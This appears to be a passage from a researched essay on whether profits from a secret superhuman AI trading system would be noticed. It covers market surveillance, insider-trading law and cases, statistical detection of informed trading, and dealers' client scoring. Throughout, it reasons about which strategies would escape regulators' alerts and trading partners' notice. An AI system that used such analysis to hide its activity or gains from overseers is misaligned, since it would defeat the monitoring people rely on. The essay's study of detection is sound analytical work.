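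Jane Street's results show that a long record of profitable months does not rule out a very large loss. According to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month*, the firm lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in about a decade, and still had more than $40 billion of net trading revenue for the year. It must have taken in about $55 billion by the end of June, or roughly $9 billion a month. If one month in 120 is negative and the results follow a bell curve, the average month is 2.4 standard deviations above zero, so one standard deviation is about $3.8 billion. A $15 billion loss would then be more than six standard deviations below the average, which a bell curve would produce once in several billion months. This estimate is crude because the firm has grown so much, but a bell curve was plainly the wrong model for its results.

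In a memo quoted in the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn's *AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, Jane Street attributed much of its July loss to the same trades that had done so well in the second quarter. Anyone who had measured the firm's skill in June would have credited to skill some gains that were compensation for the risk of such a loss.

### What the largest trading firms earn

Whether a dollar profit counts as large depends on what other firms make, and the largest trading firms have grown very fast. Jane Street reportedly took in $10.1 billion from April to June 2025, which was startling at the time. VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026) puts its revenue for all of 2025 at $39.6 billion and describes it as a record. IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* gives revenue of $16.1 billion and a profit of $10.3 billion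 for the first quarter of 2026. Subtracting that quarter's revenue from the $55 billion for the first half of 2026 leaves about $39 billion for April to June, nearly four times as much as a year earlier.

Sing Tao's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026) attributes its figures for Citadel Securities, a market maker, to a person familiar with the firm's results. The figures for Hudson River Trading, which trades with its own money, come from a one-line news item, 东方财富网's *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026). Virtu, a market maker once famous for its unbroken runs of winning days, is publicly traded and publishes its own results, which it discussed on the call transcribed in Benzinga's *Virtu Finl Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

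| Firm | Period | Net trading revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | 2025 | $39.6 billion |
| Jane Street | January to July 2026 | More than $40 billion, after the July loss |
| Citadel Securities | January to September 2026 | More than $15 billion |
| Citadel Securities | July to September 2026 | More than $3.4 billion |
| Hudson River Trading | April to June 2026 | $11.4 billion |
| Virtu | July to September 2026 | $704 million (adjusted) |

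These are revenues, before wages, interest and other costs. Jane Street's figures also include gains on long-term investments, such as its stakes in the AI developer Anthropic and the data-centre company CoreWeave, which have little to do with skill at minute-to-minute trading.

Virtu also discloses its trading capital, $3.4 billion, so its revenue for the quarter was about 21% of that capital. That would be extraordinary for a pension fund, but a market maker can do it regularly because it reuses the same money many times a day and earns a tiny amount each time. A high return on capital is therefore anomalous only if it is high compared with the returns of similar traders.

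### The same profit at an old firm and a new one

Jane Street took in an average of about $158 million per trading day in 2025. An extra $100 million from a secret AI system would have been less than one day's revenue, and no outsider could have found it in the yearly total. An extra $1 billion would have raised that total by only 2.5%. Virtu averages about $11 million a day, so an extra $100 million would equal about nine days' revenue, and analysts who follow the shares would ask about it.

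A much larger sum could also go unnoticed in Jane Street's totals. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* takes $10 billion as the lower end of its main case, which is a quarter of the firm's 2025 revenue. But the firm's revenue has recently changed by more than that from one quarter to the next, for ordinary reasons such as turbulent markets and the rising value of AI companies. People inside the firm would be much more likely to notice, since its lawsuit against Millennium suggests that they track each strategy separately.

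Large profits stand out more at a new company. A company that starts with $50 million and makes $100 million in its first year has tripled its money. If it makes $10 billion, it has earned about two-thirds of what Citadel Securities took in over nine record months, without that firm's staff, clients or two decades of history. Even with Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund is the usual example of lasting and unexplained success, people had decades to get used to the results.

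A newcomer's profit can stand out and still be weak evidence of skill. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made very large gains on AI-related shares in the first half of 2026. IBTimes UK reports that its portfolio then fell 67% in July, when lenders demanded more collateral and the fund had to sell most of its shares to Citadel, Griffin's hedge fund company. A hypothetical fund that gains 60% in six months with a yearly volatility of 80% has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.45 and a t-statistic of only about 1. Luck alone would produce a t-statistic at least that high in roughly one account out of six.

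A large trading profit might not look unusual in the accounts of an AI developer that traded its own cash, even though the company would be new to the markets. If it had $20 billion, a profit of $1 billion would be a 5% return, only slightly more than the 4% it could earn on government bills. For three employees who started with $1 million, the same profit would be a thousand times their money.

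## What makes profits suspicious to market surveillance

A profit is suspicious when the trading behind it resembles a known kind of misconduct, and surveillance departments look almost entirely for such trading. A profit can therefore be anomalous without being suspicious. If someone turns $10,000 into $1 million by holding one chip maker's shares for fifteen years, no surveillance analyst would spend much time on it. A clerk who makes $15,000 on his first purchase of a company's shares, two weeks before a takeover bid, is more likely to be investigated because his trade resembles insider trading.

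Insider trading usually involves buying or selling shortly before news, often by people with links to the company. Manipulators place orders that push a price in their favor, as India's securities regulator alleged Jane Street did in 2025. Surveillance programs also look for accounts that act together, because one person may control several accounts or pass tips to friends. None of these patterns requires a large profit, and some cases include trades that lost money.

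### From alert to referral

FINRA does much of the surveillance of US shares and options. Its search for insider trading usually starts with an announcement rather than a trader. Suppose a takeover bid lifts a share from $100 to $130. A program detects the jump and lists the accounts that bought the share or options on it in the preceding several weeks. Accounts rank higher if they had never traded the share before, if the purchase was far larger than their usual ones, or if they sold everything right after the news.

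An analyst then compares the list with what the public knew at the time. If a newspaper had reported rumours of a bid, many new buyers would be unremarkable, and the analyst may close the alert. Otherwise FINRA asks the company for a history of the deal and the names of everyone who knew about it, including outside lawyers and bankers. It also sends those people a list of account holders who made well-timed trades and asks whether they recognise anyone.

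This step depends on honest and careful answers. InvestmentNews' *Ex-adviser associate settles SEC insider trading case, pays $143,000* describes an investment firm that had banned its staff from trading on confidential information and had a procedure for answering FINRA's inquiries. An employee with access to such information allegedly traded on it anyway. The SEC credited FINRA with helping its investigation.

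FINRA can discipline brokers but not their clients, so it refers suspicious clients to the SEC, which can demand bank and telephone records and take people to court. The SEC's own analysts also search by trader, comparing one account's trades across many announcements. Buying before five takeovers is much harder to put down to luck than buying before one. The CAT's customer IDs make these searches easier.

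Futures exchanges monitor their own markets. At the CFTC, analysts in the Division of Market Oversight gather data and write a referral, and lawyers in the Division of Enforcement decide whether to investigate further. In the European Union, brokers and exchanges must report suspicious orders and trades to the national regulator. Sweden's regulator received 469 reports of suspected insider trading in 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Cravath-anställd åtalas för insiderhandel i klientaffärer* (2026), or fewer than two per trading day.

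Whether these searches would flag a superhuman trader depends on how it makes money. A system that predicted takeovers from public documents would keep buying shortly before announcements, which would set off alerts even though it broke no law. A system that earned a few cents at a time from thousands of small regularities in prices would trade before announcements about as often as anyone else, so it could make far more money and never appear on FINRA's lists.

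### Why skill is no offence

American law does not forbid trading on better information than others have. Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York printer that prepared takeover documents. The documents left out the companies' names, but he worked them out from other details, bought shares in the targets and made about $30,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1980 because he had no duty to the shareholders who sold to him.

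Chiarella would probably lose today. In 1997, in a case against the lawyer James O'Hagan, the Court accepted that people commit fraud if they trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, such as an employer or client. The CFTC's insider trading cases rest on the same theory. According to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026), traders can be liable for betting on an event if they can influence it or if they use confidential information in breach of an existing duty.

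Under European law, trading while in possession of inside information can be illegal even without a breach of duty. But under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, research and estimates based on public data do not in themselves count as inside information. Trading on an AI system's forecast made from company accounts, weather reports and past prices would normally be lawful under both systems, however accurate the forecast is. The three employees in the earlier example would face more legal risk than their company, because a court might treat the secret system's forecasts as their employer's confidential information.

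### Cases over small sums

Suspicious trading can lead to an arrest even when the profit is less than the price of a new car. On 12 November 2026, federal authorities arrested Chetram Balli, 54, a document specialist who had worked at a large law firm since about 1989. The criminal complaint does not name the firm, but NewsBreak's *Ex-Cravath Staffer Charged With Trading Ahead Of Five Deals* (2026) cites a report that identifies it as Cravath, Swaine & Moore. Cravath has confirmed that Balli no longer works there.

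Prosecutors accuse a man of trading ahead of five deals and put his gain at $71,756, according to Realtid's *Han såg miljardaffärerna först* (2026). In a parallel lawsuit, the SEC adds three deals but estimates his gain at about $55,000. The charges are unproven.

His alleged trades fit the pattern that FINRA's programs search for. In May 2025 he bought about 14,900 shares of the software company E2open, which he had never owned before. A takeover bid followed less than two weeks later, and two days after that he sold all his shares for a gain of $14,978. In November he bought 1,242 shares of Forge Global at an average of $26.30 and sold them about a week later at $44.21, making roughly $22,000. Prosecutors also included his purchase of Paramount Skydance shares before the company's $110 billion takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, although he made nothing on the shares.

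Balli's broker closed his account in August 2026. According to the SEC, he told a new broker that he was unemployed, then carried on trading there. His trades through both brokers would still have had the same customer ID in the CAT.

Prediction markets produce even smaller cases. Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated exchange, lists contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as the president using a certain word in a speech. Gabriel Perez, who operated President Trump's teleprompter and could read the speeches in advance, opened an account on 8 December 2025 and began trading the next day. Kalshi's surveillance system detected trades that did not fit typical patterns, a spokesperson told CBS News (*Ex-White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for insider bets*, 2026).

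The company froze more than $90,000 of his profits and referred him to the CFTC, which later put his total profit at $107,500. He agreed to give up that sum, pay a $65,000 penalty and stop trading for three years. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan declined to open a criminal investigation, according to Mondaq's *The High Price Of Insider Information* (2026).

Perez reportedly won 39 of 49 trades, a figure that techAU's *Kalshi detected a teleprompter technician betting on Trump's speeches* (2026) takes from NBC News. To judge whether such a record is remarkable, an exchange has to compare the trader's wins with the prices they paid. If each contract cost 50 cents and paid a dollar, a person guessing at random would win 39 or more in about one of every 50,000 sets of 49 trades. If each cost 80 cents, the prices would imply about 39 wins.

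Kalshi has applied this kind of comparison to much smaller sums. Katten's *Know The Outcome?* (2026) reports that Kalshi investigated an editor for a YouTube channel because of "near-perfect trading success on markets with low odds". The editor, who knew what was in the channel's videos before they came out, had made $5,397.58. Mondaq's *CFTC And Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi also penalised two political candidates who had each bought less than $100 of contracts on their own races. KGTV's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Kalshi was reviewing a handful of small bets on the next White House press secretary.

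Kalshi can pursue such small sums partly because it deals with its customers directly and knows their names, and because often only a few people could know the answer in advance. Since 2026 it has required customers to disclose their employer before betting in markets where inside information is a particular risk, so it can check soon after an alert whether the employer is linked to the bet.

Of these cases, the editor's is the closest to an alert triggered by skill, because an improbable run of wins was enough to start an inquiry. A superhuman forecaster who regularly won long-shot bets on Kalshi would probably get the same attention. A similar run drew regulators' attention on Polymarket, another prediction market, where the US soldier Gannon Ken Van Dyke allegedly made more than $404,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Bad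 Bets* (2026), his success looked statistically improbable without inside information. Prosecutors allege that Van Dyke helped plan the operation, and he is contesting the charges.

### The 2026 oil-futures inquiry

The oil trades of spring 2026 were thousands of times larger than Balli's and have been much harder for investigators to explain. At about 6:49 a.m. on 23 March, traders sold futures on at least 6 million barrels of crude oil within two minutes, more than 8.5 times the typical volume. Anadolu's *US market regulator appointee halted probe into oil trading* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting of these figures. Traders also bought and sold more than $2 billion of S&P 500 futures.

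About fifteen minutes later, Trump announced that he was postponing strikes on Iran's energy plants. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell by up to 14% and share prices rose. Anyone who had sold 6 million barrels gained $6 million for each dollar the price fell.

The pattern recurred on 7 April, when investors bet about $950 million on oil prices hours before the United States and Iran announced a ceasefire. More trades followed on 17 and 21 April. TRACE International's *Questions Mount Over an Investigation of Oil Futures Trades* (2026) puts the total value of the suspicious trades at more than $2.6 billion. That is the amount wagered, so the profits were much smaller.

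On 9 April, two senators asked the CFTC to investigate, in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published. By 15 April the agency was examining the trades of 23 March and 7 April and had asked the exchanges for Tag 50 identifiers, according to CNA's *US probes suspicious oil trades made before Trump Iran pivots, source says*. It could request records of US crude trades directly from CME Group. For Brent, which trades in London, it had to go through the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, according to NDTV's *US Investigates Suspicious Oil Trades Made Before Trump's Iran Policy Shifts*.

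In May the Wall Street Journal obtained trading records that named some of the firms. The table gives their estimated results on crude futures they bought and sold on 23 March, as reported in Mint's version of the article. The Journal used average prices adjusted for volume and left out trades in related assets, so a firm's actual profit that day could have been quite different.

| Firm | Estimated result | Reported as of interest to the CFTC |
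|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | Gain of about $19 million | No |
| Forza Fund | Gain of about $10 million | Yes |
| Qube Research & Technologies | Gain of about $5 million | Yes |
| Tower Research Capital | Gain of more than $3 million | No |
| Virtu | Gain of about $3 million | No |
| Paragon Trading Partners | Gain of about $3 million | No |
| TTG Capital | Gain of about $1 million | No |
| Totsa, the trading arm of TotalEnergies | Gain of about $200,000 | Yes |
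| Jump Trading | Loss of about $15 million | No |

The CFTC was interested in at least three firms. The newspaper could not determine why, and nobody had accused the firms of wrongdoing. The size of the profits alone cannot explain the CFTC's interest, since Totsa's gain was about a hundredth of Jane Street's. Jane Street's $19 million gain was only about 7% of its average daily revenue that quarter.

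Some of the firms gave ordinary explanations for their trades. Qube said its models drew on many sources of data and that it had not made a directional bet on a particular geopolitical event. Some firms that the CFTC had approached pointed to a Semafor headline, published at 6:50 a.m., about the White House looking for a way out of the war. TotalEnergies said it was unaware of any investigation into Totsa's crude trading, and a representative of Metabit Trading, a Chinese firm linked to Forza Fund, said the CFTC had not contacted Metabit.

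If the reported times are right, the surge began at 6:49 and the headline was published at 6:50, so the headline cannot explain the earliest sales. It could explain later ones, since it was a plausible reason to sell oil and a trading program can react to a headline in a fraction of a second. The published times are too coarse to confirm that the surge began first. The exchanges' records are much more precise, so investigators should be able to establish which firms sold before the headline and which sold after.

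Timing would still not prove what a trader knew. Tim Skirrow of the consultancy Energy Aspects told Bloomberg that "either someone got very lucky or knew something", according to The New Republic's *Trump Official Tries to Kill Report on Perfectly Timed Oil Trades*. The trader could also have made a good forecast from public information. Market data alone lets the CFTC judge only how unusual a trade was for that firm. Trading very aggressively or against the firm's normal strategy would be a warning sign, but a firm whose programs trade on news at all hours may have no obvious normal pattern.

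Investigators can look for evidence outside the market, such as messages between a trader and an official. In May the Justice Department was also reported to be investigating, and it can use the threat of criminal charges to get witnesses to talk. The same month, a group of senators wrote to the CFTC asking for a public update and a staff briefing by 15 June (Senator Warnock's office, 2026). They also asked how many employees the agency had watching for manipulation in commodity futures.

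In October, Bloomberg reported a dispute inside the CFTC. Analysts in the Division of Market Oversight had identified participants in the 23 March trades and sent a referral to the Division of Enforcement. According to unnamed sources, Mel Gunewardena, a newly hired adviser to the agency's chairman, then told a supervisor to retract the referral and took over the analysis himself. An official said the original findings focused on the United States and the agency needed a broader review that included swaps and foreign markets.

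That reason has some merit, since Brent trades in London and a firm's futures may be only part of its position. But it does not explain why the analysts had to withdraw their referral instead of adding to it. Aitan Goelman, a former CFTC enforcement director, told Bloomberg that no previous administration he knew of had done this.

The current enforcement director, David Miller, said in October that the investigation remained open. TRACE International's account of 19 November also describes it as open and reports no charges. By then, eight months after the first trades, the profits had been recorded and flagged, and were partly public. Officials had identified at least some of the traders but had not publicly explained how they came to hold profitable positions.

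### A screen for returns

After Bernard Madoff's fraud, the SEC once ran a program that started its inquiries from investment returns. Madoff had reported gains of roughly 10% a year with hardly a losing month. Harry Markopolos, who worked at another investment firm, repeatedly warned the SEC from 2000 onwards that no real strategy could produce such smooth results. Madoff had invented the trades, but the fraud came to light only when he confessed in December 2008.

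The SEC's enforcement division later set up the Aberrational Performance Inquiry. Its staff compared hedge funds' reported returns with the funds' stated strategies and with market benchmarks, and looked more closely at funds whose results did not fit. In March 2011 Robert Khuzami, then the enforcement director, told members of Congress that the SEC was looking for funds that steadily beat market indexes by 3%.

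Hedge fund managers could object that their clients pay them to beat the index. A 3% rule would flag skilled managers, along with many who were merely lucky. Suppose that managers have no skill and that their yearly returns differ from the index with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. About 35% of them would beat it by at least 3 points in a given year, and about 4% would do so three years in a row, which is roughly 350 managers among 8,000 funds.

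Khuzami's 3% was probably shorthand. The SEC described its method as proprietary risk analytics and did not publish the thresholds. In *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud* (2012), Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool found that funds that later faced charges had set off similar statistical warnings more often than other funds. A warning is therefore a reason to examine a fund, but an honest fund can also set one off.

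In December 2011 the SEC announced several cases from the inquiry, and by October 2012 it had counted seven. In 2013 a jury convicted one defendant, Michael Balboa, a portfolio manager who had inflated the value of his fund's Nigerian securities. The SEC accused another, the firm ThinkStrategy, of exaggerating its funds' performance and size. The cases concerned false statements to investors. A fund with real profits from a secret AI system might have attracted the same questions, but it could have answered them with genuine trading records.

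It is unclear whether the inquiry still runs under that name. Even at its height, it covered hedge funds, which report returns to investors. It would have missed an AI developer trading its own cash or an employee trading in a personal account. The SEC now also receives hedge fund returns through Form PF, which did not exist when the inquiry began.

### How much surveillance misses

Prosecuted cases cannot show how much misconduct surveillance misses. Vinay Patel and Tālis Putniņš tried to estimate it in *How Much Insider Trading Happens in Stock Markets?* (2020). They collected US insider trading prosecutions and used a statistical model that treats each one as the result of two events: somebody traded illegally, and the authorities caught them. In its simplest form,

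share of deals with a prosecution = share with insider trading × chance of detection

If 5% of takeovers led to a prosecution and the authorities caught a quarter of offenders, insider trading would have occurred in 20% of takeovers. But researchers observe only the prosecution rate. To estimate separately how often insider trading occurs and how often the authorities catch it, they need factors that affect one much more than the other. For example, a larger budget for the regulator should make detection more likely without making a tip more valuable.

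Patel and Putniņš estimated that insider trading occurs in about one in five takeovers and one in twenty quarterly earnings announcements, and that there is at least four times as much of it as is prosecuted. The accuracy of these estimates depends heavily on whether their model correctly separates how often people offend from how often they are caught, and nobody has a full list of offenders to check them against.

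In *Informed Options Trading Prior to Takeover Announcements* (2019), Patrick Augustin, Menachem Brenner and Marti Subrahmanyam avoided this problem by looking at trading volumes. They studied 1,859 US takeovers between 1996 and 2012. For each target company, they estimated normal options trading volume, then tested whether volume was unusually high in the thirty days before the announcement. They found unusually high volume in about 25% of cases, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The increase was greatest in cheap, short-dated options that pay off only if the price rises soon, which is what someone who knew about a bid would want.

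Some of that volume had innocent causes, such as press rumours or investors guessing that a bid was coming. The researchers concluded that such causes probably explained no more than about half of it. The SEC had brought cases over options trading in fewer than one in ten of the takeovers. The comparison suggests that the authorities miss many offenders, but unusual volume does not identify a particular buyer or prove that the buyer broke a duty.

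For *Chasing Private Information* (2019), Marcin Kacperczyk and Emiliano Pagnotta collected more than 5,000 trades made on inside information from SEC cases and checked whether standard measures of informed trading were unusual on those days. Volume and volatility were higher than normal. But the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower, although in theory it should widen when market makers fear a better-informed client. Wide gaps would therefore have been a poor warning sign for a surveillance program trying to detect these trades.

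Their sample contains only people the SEC caught, and those who escaped may have traded differently. The researchers partly addressed this by looking separately at cases that began with whistleblowers, which do not depend on the trades having looked unusual. In a later paper, *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (2024), they used 530 SEC investigations and found that insiders traded less aggressively when they faced higher penalties. If so, enforcement reduces illegal trading but also makes some of what remains harder to see in market data.

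All three groups studied trading on inside information, which surveillance programs are designed to find, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often profits from lawful skill are detected. But if regulators miss most of the suspicious trades they are looking for, it is hard to be confident that they would notice profits they are not looking for.

Each further offence gives the authorities another chance to catch a trader. If each offence carried an independent 25% risk of detection, the chance of being caught at least once would be about 76% after five offences and 94% after ten. But the risks are not independent, because whatever hides a trader the first time may work again. In May 2026 the SEC charged 21 people over an alleged decade-long insider trading scheme that used information from several global law firms, according to Newsfile's *SEC Charges 21 Individuals with Alleged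 Wide-Reaching Insider Trading Scheme* (2026).

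## What trading partners learn from losing

A firm that keeps losing to an honest trader has a reason to investigate them, even though regulators may not. A market maker earns a little on most trades and loses on others, especially when the client knows something that the price does not yet reflect. If the market maker's selling price is too low, the people who know it are the keenest to buy, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. An insider, a rival with a faster computer and a superhuman forecaster all cost the market maker money in this way, whether or not their trading is legal, so it tries to measure how much each client costs.

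### What the gap between two prices pays for

Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of adverse selection in 1985. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110. A fraction m of traders know its value. They buy if it is worth $110 and sell if it is worth $90, while everyone else buys or sells at random. The market maker knows neither the value nor which traders are informed, and must quote its prices before the next order arrives.

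If the share is worth $110, the next order is a purchase with probability m + (1 − m)/2, which equals (1 + m)/2. If it is worth $90, only the uninformed buy, and the probability is (1 − m)/2. Since both values were equally likely to begin with, a purchase raises the chance that the share is worth $110 to (1 + m)/2. The share's expected value after a purchase is then

110 × (1 + m)/2 + 90 × (1 − m)/2 = 100 + 10m

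This is the fair selling price. At a lower price the market maker would lose money on average, and at a higher one a competitor would undercut it. The same reasoning gives a buying price of 100 − 10m. The gap between the two prices is $1 if m is 5% and $2 if m is 10%. *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (2026) gives the general rule that the gap equals the informed fraction times the range of possible values.

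At m = 10%, the market maker sells at $101. In 100 trades, ten informed traders gain $9 each and ninety uninformed traders lose an average of $1 each, so the market maker breaks even. The informed traders' gains come entirely from the uninformed traders, few of whom would notice such small losses.

Each order also changes the market maker's estimate of the share's value. At m = 10%, every purchase multiplies the odds that the share is worth $110 by 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. Once purchases outnumber sales by ten, the probability that it is worth $110 is 88%, and its expected value is about $107.60. *Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (Touzo, Marsili and Zagier, 2020) notes that both quotes eventually converge on the true value. By then the market maker has learned what the informed traders knew about the share, but not who those traders were.

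The model assumes that the market maker knows m. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo, 2008) calls this assumption "not necessarily very realistic". The arrival of a secret AI system would raise m without the market maker's knowledge. If the market maker kept setting its quotes for 5% informed traders when the true figure was 10%, it would lose $9.50 to each informed trader and gain 50 cents from each of the others, an average loss of 50 cents per trade. But the result of a single trade varies by about $10 either way, so the market maker would need about 1,600 trades, each in a different share, before its average loss was two standard deviations from zero.

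A trading partner would need far fewer trades to detect an informed client if it knew which client had sent each order. Ten or twenty trades by the same client would be enough, because in this model an informed client wins every time, whereas an uninformed client wins ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. Real informed clients are sometimes wrong, so knowing the client's identity helps less in practice.

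### How much an informed trader can take

Albert Kyle's model, also from 1985, shows how large an order an informed trader should place. In the one-period version, a single trader knows that a share now priced at p₀ is really worth v, and orders x shares. Other investors trade for unrelated reasons, and their purchases minus their sales come to a random number u. As *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model* (2020) explains, the market maker receives only the combined order, x + u, and cannot tell how much of it is informed. It sets the price at

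p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

where λ is the amount by which each additional share moves the price. The informed trader expects to gain v − p₀ − λx on each of x shares. A larger order earns that gain on more shares but makes all of them more expensive. *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) derives the best order and the resulting profit:

x = (v − p₀) / 2λ

expected profit = (v − p₀)² / 4λ

The market maker chooses λ so that the price equals the share's value on average, given the combined order. If the share's value and the background orders both follow bell curves, λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ), where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the share's value and σᵤ is that of the background orders.

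If σᵥ is $10 and σᵤ is 100,000 shares, every 1,000 shares move the price by five cents. A trader who knows that a $100 share is worth $110 buys 100,000 shares, expecting to pay $105 each and make $500,000. Buying 200,000 shares would push the expected price to $110 and leave no profit. If the background orders double, λ halves, and the trader can buy 200,000 shares at the same expected price of $105 and make $1 million. Over many occasions the average profit is σᵥσᵤ / 2, so it grows in proportion to the background trading.

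On average, the price moves halfway to the true value, however much background trading there is. Half of the market maker's uncertainty, measured as variance, remains. A combined order of 100,000 shares might come from someone who knows the true value, or it might be a fairly ordinary day's imbalance among traders who don't.

The formula also gives a crude idea of scale. If a share's value is uncertain by 2% a day and its background purchases and sales typically differ by $100 million, a trader with perfect foresight would earn about $1 million a day from it. To make $10 billion in a year, a developer would need perfect foresight in about forty such shares every trading day.

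The informed trader in Kyle's model depends on anonymity. *The Privacy Subsidy* (2026) describes a version of the model by Huddart, Hughes and Levine in which the trader must disclose each trade afterwards. Prices then become accurate sooner, and the trader earns less.

### Markouts and client scores

Trading firms cannot observe m or λ directly, but they can measure a *markout*, the change in price after a trade from the point of view of the firm that filled the order. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses markouts to measure adverse selection. A sale was costly if the price rose afterwards, because the firm could have sold for more by waiting.

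In the earlier example, a market maker sold 2,000 shares to a small company. Suppose it charged $50.01 when the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices was $50.00. If the midpoint ten seconds later is $50.04, the market maker is down three cents a share, or $60. A single result like this is no use as evidence, but the market maker can score a client by averaging the results of the client's last thousand orders.

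Firms have to rule out other causes of a loss before they blame the client. *Quality-Adjusted Hit-Ratio Targeting in Corporate Bond Market Making* (2026) subtracts the part of each markout that comes from general market moves, interest earned on the bond, the issuer's bonds being cheap or expensive relative to others, and trading by index funds. Only the remainder counts against the client. A fund that buys bonds the dealer has priced too low on public information can therefore cost the dealer money without hurting its own score. Some of a superhuman trader's profits might come from such trades, and the dealer would then correct its pricing model rather than suspect the client.

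It is hard to predict which individual trades will be costly. *Detecting Toxic Flow* (Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2023) studied 462,023 euro-dollar trades that six clients made with LMAX Broker between June and October 2022. It calls a trade *toxic* if the client could have closed it at a profit within a set time. Only 6.6% of trades were toxic within one second, but 71% were within 70 seconds. Exchange rates fluctuate, so most trades show a brief profit sooner or later, and a trade can be toxic even if the client had no special information.

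The researchers trained a neural network on the first month of data and tested it on the rest, updating it as trade outcomes became known. Its 183 inputs described the market and the client's position, cash and record. They measured accuracy as the chance that the network would rate a randomly chosen toxic trade as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Accuracy at 30 seconds |
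|---|---|
| Neural network, updated after trades | 62.5% |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 56.8% |
| Logistic regression | 50.0% |
| Running average of past toxic trades | About 50% |

The running average represents common industry practice. It did badly partly because the six clients looked so alike, with between 50% and 63% of each client's trades toxic at 30 seconds. Removing client-specific information reduced the network's predictive ability by nearly 20% for the busiest client. An accuracy of 62.5% is a modest edge for judging one trade, but a dealer can judge a client by averaging over thousands of trades. Nobody knows whether any of these six clients had superior information, so the study cannot show how reliably a dealer would identify a client who did.

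A dealer can respond to a client who keeps winning by quoting wider prices or by passing the client's trades on to the wider market instead of keeping the risk. *Strategic OTC market making with reputation feedback* (2026) models a dealer that can also reject a trade if the price has moved too far against the dealer by the time the request arrives. The dealer can make these commercial decisions without finding out why the client wins.

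A dealer may even want to keep a client it loses money to. Pintér, Wang and Zou (2022) argue in a Bank of England working paper, *Information chasing versus adverse selection*, that dealers sometimes give better prices to well-informed traders because seeing those traders' orders helps dealers set their next quotes. In *Strategic Learning and Trading in Broker-Mediated Markets*, Agsha, Drissi and Sánchez-Betancourt (2024) model a broker that estimates an informed client's private forecast from the client's orders and trades on the estimate. In simulations, this was worth about as much to the broker as its transaction costs, while a broker that used only market prices did no better than one that followed a simple fixed rule. Donnelly and Li (2025) extend the idea to several brokers who serve the same informed client in *Liquidity Competition Between Brokers and an Informed Trader*.

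If dealers behave this way, a superhuman trader would lose some of its profit to imitators. But a dealer that earns money by copying a client has good reason not to tell anyone about the client.

### Trading against someone without a name

LMAX Broker knows its clients by name, but firms that trade on Nasdaq, Euronext or the London Stock Exchange do not learn whom they traded with. They can calculate a markout for every trade they fill, but they cannot group the results by trading partner, so they are closer to the market maker that needed 1,600 trades than to the one that needed ten or twenty.

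Measures based on anonymous data can also move in the wrong direction, as the gap between buying and selling prices did in Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's insider cases. *Public Trader Identity* (Zhai 2026) cites a similar result by Collin-Dufresne and Fos, in which measured adverse selection fell while well-informed investors were trading.

Zhai's own study shows how much a persistent label helps. Hyperliquid, the largest decentralised exchange for perpetual futures (contracts that track an asset's price and never expire), publishes every order with the address of the wallet that sent it. Zhai collected 14.3 million orders that traded immediately against waiting quotes, worth $84.3 billion, from July 2026. Zhai then scored the 2,314 wallets with at least 100 such orders in bitcoin, ether or solana contracts over ten days. The scores were based on the average price move in the ten seconds after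 each order.

The ranking largely held over the next ten days, with a rank correlation of 0.52 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation). The costs were concentrated in very few accounts. Orders from the top tenth, 231 wallets, preceded an average move of 2.2 hundredths of a percent in their favour, or $220 on $1 million of trades. For the bottom eight-tenths, the average move never exceeded 0.6 hundredths of a percent. Anyone with the public data could therefore have identified the most expensive opponents within ten days, even without knowing their names.

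Zhai then tried to predict the price one second ahead. A model that used only anonymous data explained 10.88% of the variation, and adding the activity of the top wallets raised this to 12.31%. To check that the gain did not come simply from how active those wallets were, Zhai repeated the test with 200 groups of equally active wallets from outside the top tenth. The top wallets' gain was 1.6 times the largest gain from any of these groups. Knowing which wallets were trading clearly improved the prediction, but most of the predictive power came from the anonymous order book.

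One owner may control several wallets, and a high score does not prove that the owner has private information. For a hidden AI system, the ten-second horizon matters more. A program that reacts to small price movements thousands of times a day would soon get a score, but a forecaster who buys today because of what a company will report in three months may look harmless ten seconds later.

### Would traders know first?

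Mollick predicted that traders would be the first to know of a superhuman AI, in a scenario where, as quoted by Coinlive, "an unknown firm is on the winning side of all of them". Traders would have to discover that someone was better informed, and then work out that the advantage came from a machine. Knowing who that someone was would help a great deal.

Professional trading firms measure their results daily, so they would probably notice the effect of a fast and successful newcomer as quickly as Jane Street noticed the collapse of its strategy. But they could also explain their falling profits by ordinary competition. Interactive Brokers, an online broker, describes a cycle in which someone discovers a pattern, others copy it and invest heavily, and the profit disappears. Language models may speed up this cycle, because many firms can now test the same ideas on the same public data. A firm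 whose returns shrink in 2026 can therefore blame competitors using ordinary AI tools.

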